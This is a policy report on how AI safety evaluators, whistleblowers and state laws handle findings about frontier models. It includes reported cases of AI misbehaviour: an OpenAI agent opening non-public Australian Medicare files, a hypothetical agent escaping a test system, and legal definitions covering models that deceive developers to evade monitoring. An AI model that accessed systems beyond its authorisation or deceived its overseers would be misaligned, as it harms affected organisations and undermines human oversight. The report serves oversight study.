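Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, cited unnamed sources who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). An OpenAI spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

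Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "[T]alking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

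Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that the three researchers say in their open letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

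In the letter, the fired researchers also say they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email. That detail suggests the dispute may have involved access to information inside OpenAI as well as contact with evaluators.

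OpenAI replied on 9 October that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said that a public argument would not be productive (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

In its published statements, OpenAI has not identified the information involved or the rule it says the researchers broke, so outsiders can't tell whether they were careless with secrets, did what their jobs required, or were dismissed for another reason. OpenAI's relationship with METR survived, although the researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end it. METR announced the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR on 16 November. The dismissed researchers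 criticised the new terms.

Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees, the dismissals may make others less willing to talk to evaluators. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe. According to CNBC (2026), Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He had reason to present OpenAI in a bad light, and he didn't name the colleagues. Still, a written rule on what staff may tell an evaluator would have helped everyone involved.

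### The negotiations over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company and has continuing access to its models and staff. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in such evaluators and to let them publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the plan, and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

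Reuters reported in October that the companies were less generous in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. The companies worried that evaluators could take secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the talks covered having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. In a field with so few experts, the second restriction would make it harder to compare companies' safety practices.

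Reuters also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and an important part of a safety finding. For example, how a company trained a model may explain why the model misbehaves.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all its negotiations. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This was a concession, since its 2025 contract excerpts required written approval before any publication.

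By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later the company announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and access roughly equal to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model designs remain off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

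Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. The team must not share what it learns with the rest of METR, including people who work with Anthropic on other projects. An Anthropic employee who answers METR's questions is therefore, at least formally, in a clearer position than Korbak was.

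Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a risk report, still needs approval to publish. Anthropic also plans to embed staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. In an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. They also asked for protection from retaliation.

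On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded evaluations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes the announcements. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI checking whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error). OpenAI acknowledged that this covers less than METR had proposed.

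Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but an employee may be the only source for something the company would prefer to deny. Apollo can still tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm a statement.

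The main differences between the arrangements are in what the evaluator can publish:

| Arrangement | Publication | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Needs OpenAI's written approval | Confidential information, including results from unreleased models |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August 2026 | Answers to the seven agreed questions | Any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms |
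| SecureBio at Anthropic | Needs Anthropic's approval | Whatever it declines to approve |
| METR at Anthropic | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Findings on OpenAI's alignment tests | Results about models used only inside OpenAI |

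In a commentary, thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the company has not kept Altman's promise. The evaluators are there for short periods, can talk only to certain people and can't read the company's internal chats. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later agreements could go further, but the present terms give evaluators less access than an employee has.

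Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the bank examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Examiners work for the regulator and report to it, usually in confidence, whereas METR is independent and reports mainly to the public. Neither Reuters nor Clubic mentions a term that lets METR send its full findings to an authority.

METR's right to object to redactions may partly make up for this. An objection gives regulators a lead without breaking METR's contract or naming an employee, and a regulator with the power to demand documents can then ask Anthropic for the redacted passage.

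### Can the government demand an evaluator's files?

A confidentiality contract doesn't normally defeat a subpoena, because two private parties can't cancel a legal duty by agreeing to ignore it.

The Federal Trade Commission can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and comes before any lawsuit. The demand can require documents, written answers and sworn testimony, including from people and organisations the FTC doesn't suspect of anything. The recipient normally has up to 20 days to ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand, and the request usually becomes public. If the recipient still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

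Courts usually enforce an agency's demand for information, but they can refuse if the agency is abusing its power. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a nonprofit that had criticised the social network X. She found that the demand was probably retaliation for what the group had published. An evaluator could make the same argument if an agency seemed to be punishing it for an unwelcome report.

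Evaluators now face this question in practice, because METR is reportedly a subject of the FTC's industry-wide investigation. The FTC hasn't published its demands, so it is unclear what it wants from METR. It probably wants records, because it has limited power to sue nonprofits but much broader power to demand documents from them.

OpenAI would usually be a better source than METR for records of the Hugging Face incident, since it has the full transcripts. But METR probably has its own private report, the drafts and OpenAI's comments on them. The FTC could compare these with the published version to see what OpenAI had removed. If OpenAI had publicly described the incident as less serious than METR privately found, the drafts might help prove deception. They might instead show that the redactions protected real trade secrets and hid nothing important about safety.

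The FTC would have to withhold the files from public-records requests, but it could use them in court, give them to Congress, and share them with other law enforcement agencies that promised confidentiality. If the FTC sued a developer, the developer could ask to see the parts of the file about it, perhaps including secret test questions. The excerpt of OpenAI's contract gives the company a right to take part in the proceeding, so it would probably learn early of a demand for its evaluator's files.

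A company that expects evaluators' findings to reach an enforcement body may give evaluators less information. It could let them read records on its own computers without taking copies, brief them orally, or ask for shorter reports with no awkward quotations. It could also send sensitive questions to its lawyers, whose advice is usually privileged. Anthropic already withholds privileged material from METR, which is reasonable because sharing it with an outsider could end the privilege.

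The FTC can demand a company's own files, so refusing to admit an evaluator doesn't put the company's secrets beyond the agency's reach. An evaluator adds risk mainly because its staff may write down frank opinions that the company's employees would have avoided putting in writing. Some companies may refuse for that reason, but others will accept the risk in return for a credible outside report.

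The agreements signed in autumn 2026 are some evidence that companies will accept the risk. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October and OpenAI signed its four agreements a month later, both after the FTC's investigation became public. But both companies had promised to admit evaluators and were under heavy pressure to do so. It is also impossible to tell whether fear of the FTC contributed to OpenAI's narrow terms.

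Courts have ruled both ways in older disputes over researchers' files. In the 1990s two business professors, Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie, signed a confidentiality agreement with the browser company Netscape and interviewed its employees for a book. Microsoft subpoenaed their notes and recordings for its defense in a federal antitrust case. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), an appeals court refused to enforce the subpoena, partly because Microsoft could question the Netscape employees directly and partly because companies would stop talking to researchers who couldn't keep interviews confidential. An evaluator that publishes its research could cite the case, but its argument would be weaker against a government agency than against a rival company.

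Boston College was less successful in protecting its sources. Its researchers had recorded former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland and promised to keep the interviews secret until the speakers died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the recordings for the British police, and the courts made the college hand over part of the collection. The demand damaged the archive, and the college later offered to return the recordings to the interviewees. In 2019 a judge in Belfast refused to admit one man's alleged interviews as evidence because they were unreliable.

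An enforcement body can reduce this damage by asking the developer for its records first. It can then ask the evaluator only for narrow help, such as confirming that a report is genuine or supplying redacted text that the developer refuses to provide. The evaluator can prepare by storing its test questions separately from its findings and setting a routine date for deleting records it no longer needs. It has to set that date before it expects an investigation, because destroying records to keep them from investigators can be a crime.

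## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states now require the developers of the largest AI models to report some dangers even if no regulator knows to ask about them. California's governor signed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December, and the governor signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. That September, California added two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

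The three reporting laws cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most duties and the main penalties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | What the state receives | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days; every three months | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
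| New York RAISE Act | The same, plus a statement of who owns the company | 72 hours; every three months; every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | 72 hours; every three months; 30 days after the developer gets the audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
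| California SB 813 | Reports on approved auditors' methods and funding | Yearly | None, but an auditor can lose its approval | State must write the rules by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors' registration details | Updates within 90 days | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |

In all three states, a developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties in the first three rows. New York's law expressly rules out private lawsuits over violations.

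### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

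Deception by a model doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

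New York copied this list. Illinois did too in the Senate-passed version of its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

A dangerous capability is not on the list of reportable incidents, so if an evaluator finds that a model can help someone make a virus, and nobody has made one, the developer has no incident to report. The finding may still reach the state in two ways. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Officials could learn about a model from the confidential summary before its release, but the company writes that summary and decides what to include.

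In California, a company can choose a different reporting schedule if the schedule is reasonable and the company tells the state in writing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires officials to agree to the change. New York gives this work to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office can write rules that require more reporting, so New York could ask for evaluators' findings without passing another law.

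### What the state learns from auditors

Illinois is the first state to make large AI developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Senate's text, the auditor checks whether the company has followed the law's rules on safety frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. A safety framework is the company's own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, so the auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its own plan. A company could pass with a very dangerous model if it had tested the model and handled the results as it had promised in its framework.

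Under California's two newer laws, the state learns a lot about auditors but little about AI models. SB 813 (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state approve expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". These organizations must report every year on their methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but they don't have to submit their findings. Companies don't have to hire one, but they have a modest reason to. If someone sues a company for harm caused by its AI, the court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

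AB 1405 bans unregistered auditors from checking the controls that companies need in order to comply with state law. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, as the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows. The auditor doesn't have to send the state a copy, even if the company has ignored a serious danger. Financial auditors in the United States have a stronger duty. If one finds that a listed company has probably broken the law in a way that matters to its accounts, and the board doesn't fix the problem, the board or the auditor must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within days.

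It is unclear whether AB 1405 covers evaluators such as METR. A test of what a model can do is not an audit of a company's controls. But SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so an evaluator who checks whether a framework's safeguards work may be checking controls the company needs for compliance, and might have to register from 2029.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier draft of the law that would have limited auditors' disclosure of confidential information, with exceptions for cases such as official inquiries. The final law leaves disclosure to contracts between auditors and companies, which may lack such exceptions.

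### Where a California report goes

SB 53 follows some of the advice in the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a group of experts wrote for the governor in June 2025. The experts looked at how other industries report accidents and recommended a similar system for AI, with mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. They advised the state to start with a narrow definition of what to report.

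An SB 53 report goes first to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The company doesn't have to attach transcripts or name the person who noticed the problem, which protects sources well but makes the report a lead rather than strong evidence.

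The office must review every report from a developer. It can also accept reports from the public, including evaluators, but it doesn't have to review them.

California's office has no power to fine anyone. It may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include the attorney general. SB 53 also lets the attorney general pass reports on, so lawmakers seem to have expected the attorney general to have them, but the law does not require the office to send them. New York's office must at least consider sending its reports to the attorney general. In Illinois, under the Senate's text, developers report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency at the same time, so the attorney general does not have to rely on the agency to forward reports.

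Before passing on a report, California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. They don't have to ask the recipient to promise how it will use the report. They could send a report to the US Commerce Department, which might respond with export controls, as it did to Amazon's warning about Fable 5.

California's public-records law exempts incident reports, summaries about internal use, and reports from employees, so journalists and competitors can't use it to get them. But the exemption doesn't stop someone suing the developer from demanding the developer's copy. It also doesn't bind a federal agency that receives a report, and the agency would have to rely on exemptions in federal law to withhold it.

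The summaries about internal use get more protection. Only officials with a "specific need to know" may read them, and SB 53 does not include them among the documents officials may pass on. New York lets its office share such summaries with other government bodies.

From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report on incidents that leaves out the companies' names. Readers may still be able to guess which company an incident involved, because there are so few large developers.

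### Can a company's report be used against it?

SB 53 does not stop the attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. An incident is not a violation in itself. A large developer can face a penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its risks or safety framework, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith
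- fails to report an incident
- breaks its own safety framework

An honest report could help prove the last of these. Suppose a company promises in its framework that its test systems have no internet connection, but later reports that an agent escaped through one. The attorney general could use the report as a lead, demand the company's logs, and present both in court. The company couldn't withhold the logs by claiming a right against self-incrimination, because under American law only individuals have that right.

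Other reporting systems protect those who report. Pilots can avoid punishment for many honest mistakes by reporting them, and federal law keeps a hospital's reports about dangerous medical devices out of private lawsuits unless the hospital knew they were false. The expert group had studied such systems, but SB 53 includes no similar protection.

California's penalties also give companies only a weak reason to report. The maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that can face the penalty, while the EU can fine a developer 3% of its turnover or more. A company whose incident shows that it broke its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million if it reports. If it stays silent, it risks that penalty and a second one for not reporting, but only if somebody finds out. New York's limit of $3 million for later violations strengthens the incentive slightly. Bad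 publicity is probably a stronger threat, especially when an employee or a victim could reveal the incident.

A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. Because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, its lawyers have a reason to keep it vague.

### Who may speak, and to whom

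California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes most safety researchers at a developer, but probably not an engineer on another team who sees an alarming test result. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking.

The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53. The first ground is important for dangerous-capability findings because the employee doesn't need to suspect a violation, though the risk must still threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property.

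California's law protects what an employee tells the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list the state emergency office that receives companies' incident reports. The Illinois Senate text adds that state's emergency agency. Neither text lists journalists or outside evaluators.

In California, a covered employee who claims retaliation must show that the protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. A judge can quickly order the developer to stop the retaliation, and must consider whether the case would frighten other employees. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to the person who made the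 report.

Tomek Korbak was one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed. If he gave his warnings about monitoring to his managers in California and reasonably believed the danger was catastrophic, SB 53 may protect them. But it would not protect what he told METR, even if METR needed the information to understand the same danger.

SB 53 doesn't count contractors and outside evaluators as covered employees of the developer. An evaluator can report an incident to California's emergency office as a member of the public, and the public-records exemption would apply to the report. But SB 53 wouldn't stop the developer from ending the evaluator's access or suing over a confidentiality agreement. AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff if they report that the auditor broke that law, but not if they report that the audited company's model is dangerous.

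New York's AI law has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a suspected violation or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An individual tester under contract with a developer may therefore be safer in New York than in California, although they usually have to try to tell the company before going to the authorities.

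Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538* defines covered employees in the same words as California's law. The Senate's text gives them similar rights but leaves out California's rules on proof and quick court orders.

### The federal whistleblower bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people than California or Illinois law does. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, who could report to a regulator, the Justice Department or Congress, as well as inside the company. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a matching House bill.

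The bill would protect disclosures of three things: violations of federal law connected with AI, security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A safety researcher who thought a model could help an attacker kill 20 people could use the third protection, whereas SB 53 protects disclosures about dangers only above a threshold of 50 people.

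A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to a federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. The court could give them their job back and award them twice their lost pay. A company couldn't use an employment contract or an arbitration clause to take these rights away.

A tester whom a developer hires directly would probably count as a contractor. It is less clear whether METR's staff would, because they work for METR rather than the developer. The bill might not protect them if a developer ended METR's access.

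The bill is still pending. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

### The Medicare files in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September.

On the known facts, OpenAI probably didn't have to report this incident under SB 53, although the law was already in force and its definition of an incident doesn't require the harm to happen in California. There were no known deaths or injuries, and no known theft of the model's weights. An agent that breaks into a health agency's files without supervision may have carried out a cyberattack, but the attack counts as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, which reading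 files is unlikely to do.

Only the fourth kind of incident might fit. OpenAI would have had to report if the agent had deceived the company to escape its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deceiving the Australian computer system would not be enough, because the deception must be aimed at the developer. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the incident qualified, and the state could hardly question that judgement without knowing about the incident. The result would have been the same under the New York and Illinois laws if they had been in force.

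If the event had qualified, the deadline would have depended on the day in August when OpenAI found out:

| OpenAI learns of the incident | California's deadline | New York's and Illinois's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 16 August | 4 August |
| 26 August | 10 September | 29 August |
| 31 August | 15 September | 3 September |

A report on 10 September would therefore have been on time in California only if OpenAI had learned of the incident on or after 26 August. In New York and Illinois, it would have been late if OpenAI knew enough at any point in August to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred. A company might have some room to dispute this in New York, where the 72 hours run either from when the company learns enough to hold that belief or from when it "determines" that an incident has occurred. The Illinois law includes only the first starting point.

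None of the laws would have shortened the period between June and August when OpenAI didn't know that the agent had opened the files. The deadlines start when a company discovers an incident, and the laws don't specify how hard it must look for one. However, a large developer must describe in its safety framework how it identifies incidents. If OpenAI had promised in its framework to check its agents' activity every week and hadn't done so, California could have sought a penalty for the broken promise, even though OpenAI didn't have to report the event.

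Lawmakers could cover cases like this one by making companies report any unauthorised access to another organisation's systems. Developers would then file more reports, some of them trivial. That seems a reasonable tradeoff, since officials can't investigate a pattern of small break-ins if companies only have to report disasters.

### Do mandatory audits produce cautious reports?

An auditor in Illinois will have reasons to be cautious, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and the attorney general receives a redacted copy of the report. If the auditor bluntly reports a broken promise, the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million and the auditor could lose next year's contract. The developer's staff may also answer an auditor's questions less openly than those of an evaluator who reports only to the company. The auditor could therefore report "substantial" compliance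 and recommend a few improvements, giving the state very little information.

There is good evidence that auditors' reports depend on who pays them. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied compulsory pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were far more honest, and their factories polluted less.

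Both groups of audits in Gujarat were compulsory, so the experiment suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid causes more trouble than the legal duty to be audited. The Illinois Senate's text addresses part of this by barring the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and by barring fees that depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, and no official has to repeat any of the work. Judgements about a company's safety controls are also harder to check than measurements of chimney smoke.

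Supporters of the state laws compare AI audits with financial ones. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told California lawmakers that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, backed AB 1405 and SB 813 together as a lasting framework for accountability. They argue that rules on independence and competence make an auditor's findings credible, which a company's own assurances often aren't.

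The laws also make it harder for an auditor to be vague. In Illinois, the lead auditor must sign a report that describes each material deviation from the rules and explains why it happened. Under AB 1405, the auditor must list any material gaps in its access and anything within the scope of the audit that it didn't assess. A cautious auditor can still soften the conclusions, but a regulator who reads that the company refused to show certain logs knows to ask for them.

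At the same hearing, a California Chamber of Commerce representative objected that AB 1405 was premature because AI auditing had no objective standards, so a register would encourage audits of doubtful quality. Lawmakers have partly answered this by moving the start from 2027 to 2029. In SB 813, they also told the state to bring together safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Those standards may still not be ready when Illinois's first audits begin in 2028.

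If a report looks too mild, an attorney general will want to see the auditor's notes. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep the documents that support their results for at least ten years. The Illinois text lets a developer stop the auditor from copying documents, taking some notes or removing anything from the developer's offices. This protects trade secrets and test questions, but it may leave the developer with almost all the evidence of what the auditor saw.

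## Proposals for a clearinghouse

An American evaluator who finds a dangerous capability could tell the developer, CAISI, a state office or the Commerce Department, and there is no rule about who should hear first. A clearinghouse would give evaluators one place to send reports, then sort them and pass them to people who can act.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) sets out the fullest plan for a clearinghouse. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues wrote it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, after interviewing 66 experts. They borrowed the idea from software security, where people who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. They want governments and companies to get a similar head start on AI. The capabilities in the title are "dual-use" because a model that finds flaws for an attacker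 can also find them for a defender.

### Finders, a coordinator and defenders

Under the plan, finders discover a dangerous capability and report it to a coordinator, who forwards the serious reports to defenders who can reduce the danger. Finders may be a developer's own staff, contracted evaluators such as METR, government testers or independent researchers. If a model can design viruses, for example, the defenders would include the health department, the developer, and companies that make DNA to order and can refuse suspicious customers.

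Congress would require the developers of the most advanced models to report by a deadline, and would penalise false or missing reports. Anyone else could report voluntarily through an online form, and whistleblowers would have a separate channel staffed by people who understand AI. Without such a law, the coordinator could sign agreements with finders. Agencies would promise to keep the information secure and use it only as agreed, "to the extent this is legally feasible". An agreement could not, for example, cancel a prosecutor's duty to disclose evidence that helps a defendant.

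O’Brien and colleagues designed the system around four gaps:

- Evaluation: tests are not reliable or comparable enough, and experts disagree about which capabilities are dangerous.
- Reporting: companies fear leaks and regulators, employees fear retaliation, and there is no obvious office to tell.
- Coordination: the Commerce Department received some test results in 2024 but was not equipped to share them widely.
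- Defence: it is unclear which agency should handle newer risks, such as models that deceive their operators.

Part of the reporting gap comes from the legal risk evaluators face. A tester who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information may have broken the Atomic Energy Act. Someone who checks a model's recipe for an illegal drug by making the drug has committed a crime. A careful evaluator may therefore stop before confirming a finding, or not report it.

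The plan does less about the evaluation gap. It proposes more money for government testing but otherwise assumes that good tests will exist. It also proposes a common scale for deciding what to do with a report, modelled on one that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, uses for software flaws. The scale would sort reports into categories such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". Officials would first have to agree on what words like "high" mean, since one official might use it for a capability expected to kill 10 people and another for one expected to kill 1,000.

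The office would have 15 staff and an annual budget of about $8 million to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle a little more than one a week. Staff could therefore read each report much more closely than the Treasury can read the millions it receives from banks.

### What has changed since 2024

The plan would have built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to send test results to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. President Trump has since revoked the order, and no federal law has replaced the reporting requirement. In a shorter memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O’Brien and Ee (2024) warned that the next administration might revoke the order and proposed voluntary reporting backed by written agreements as a fallback.

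The memo also found no immediate concern that the models of June 2024 could greatly help attackers, so it recommended a small "fire alarm" office that could grow later. Two years later, Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found 10,000 significant software vulnerabilities in a month of testing, according to TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan*. An office designed for at most 1,000 reports a year could still handle findings about models, but not the number of vulnerabilities those models find.

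CISA, which would lead the response to cyber threats, is also weaker than it was. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), security executive Alex Stamos said that the Trump administration had hollowed out the agency and frozen many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators.

Some of the changes help. O'Brien and colleagues wrote that AI companies' employees and contractors had no whistleblower protection, but California and the EU now protect some of them. CAISI, which had barely started work in 2024, has since tested dozens of models.

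### The cyber scenario, one handover at a time

The proposal includes an imagined case in which an AI company tests a model partway through training and finds that it has become far better at attacking critical infrastructure without human help. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA checks the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions. Meanwhile, the company tightens security around the model and limits how it can be used.

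Federal agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in several kinds of infrastructure so that operators can fix them. The government also requires AI developers to protect their models better against theft. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and tries to attack American infrastructure, but does little damage.

The scenario does not cover who learns the source of the report. The answers below are inferences except where other parts of the proposal address the question.

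| Handover | Who learns the source? | What is removed? | Does an enforcement body receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company to coordinator | The coordinator learns the company's name and who took part in the tests | The model's design, training data and training methods, which the company never sends | Only if the coordinator is part of one |
| Coordinator to CISA and its working group | CISA may learn the testers' names; other members learn which company it was | Testers' personal details and parts of the company's response plan can stop at CISA | Yes, if the Justice Department sees a possible crime |
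| CISA to the National Security Council | Senior officials learn the company's name | Probably little, because they have to judge the danger | Yes, in effect, because the president can direct enforcement bodies |
| Agencies to infrastructure operators | Operators need not learn which model found the flaw | Everything except the flaw and its fix | Sometimes, because agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency also regulate operators |

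O'Brien and colleagues say that companies should not risk "regulatory liability" by sharing test results, but they want the Justice Department in every working group for matters that could lead to prosecution. The group on biological weapons would include the export-control bureau, and the one on deception and persuasion would include the Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection staff. O'Brien and colleagues count it as an advantage that the coordinator could send each report to a whole group at once. A company's lawyers would probably see this as a reason to report as little as possible. The coordinator could reduce this risk by sending the first report only to the lead agency, which would bring in enforcement staff if it saw signs of a crime.

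CISA's check creates a different risk: if CISA repeats the original test, another set of officials will have a copy of the evaluator's questions. The proposal's list of trade secrets to leave out of a report does not include these questions. CISA could instead write its own, which would protect the evaluator's method and provide independent support for the finding. It would need access to the model, and in the scenario the company cooperates.

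The source in the scenario is also the easiest kind to protect, because a company that reports its own model cannot lose access to it. If a contracted evaluator made the discovery, it would normally tell the company, which would then have to report it. If the company decided that the result was not serious, the evaluator would be in a difficult position, because by the paper's own account there is no clear way to settle such a disagreement. The evaluator could go directly to the coordinator, but the company would easily guess who had reported the result.

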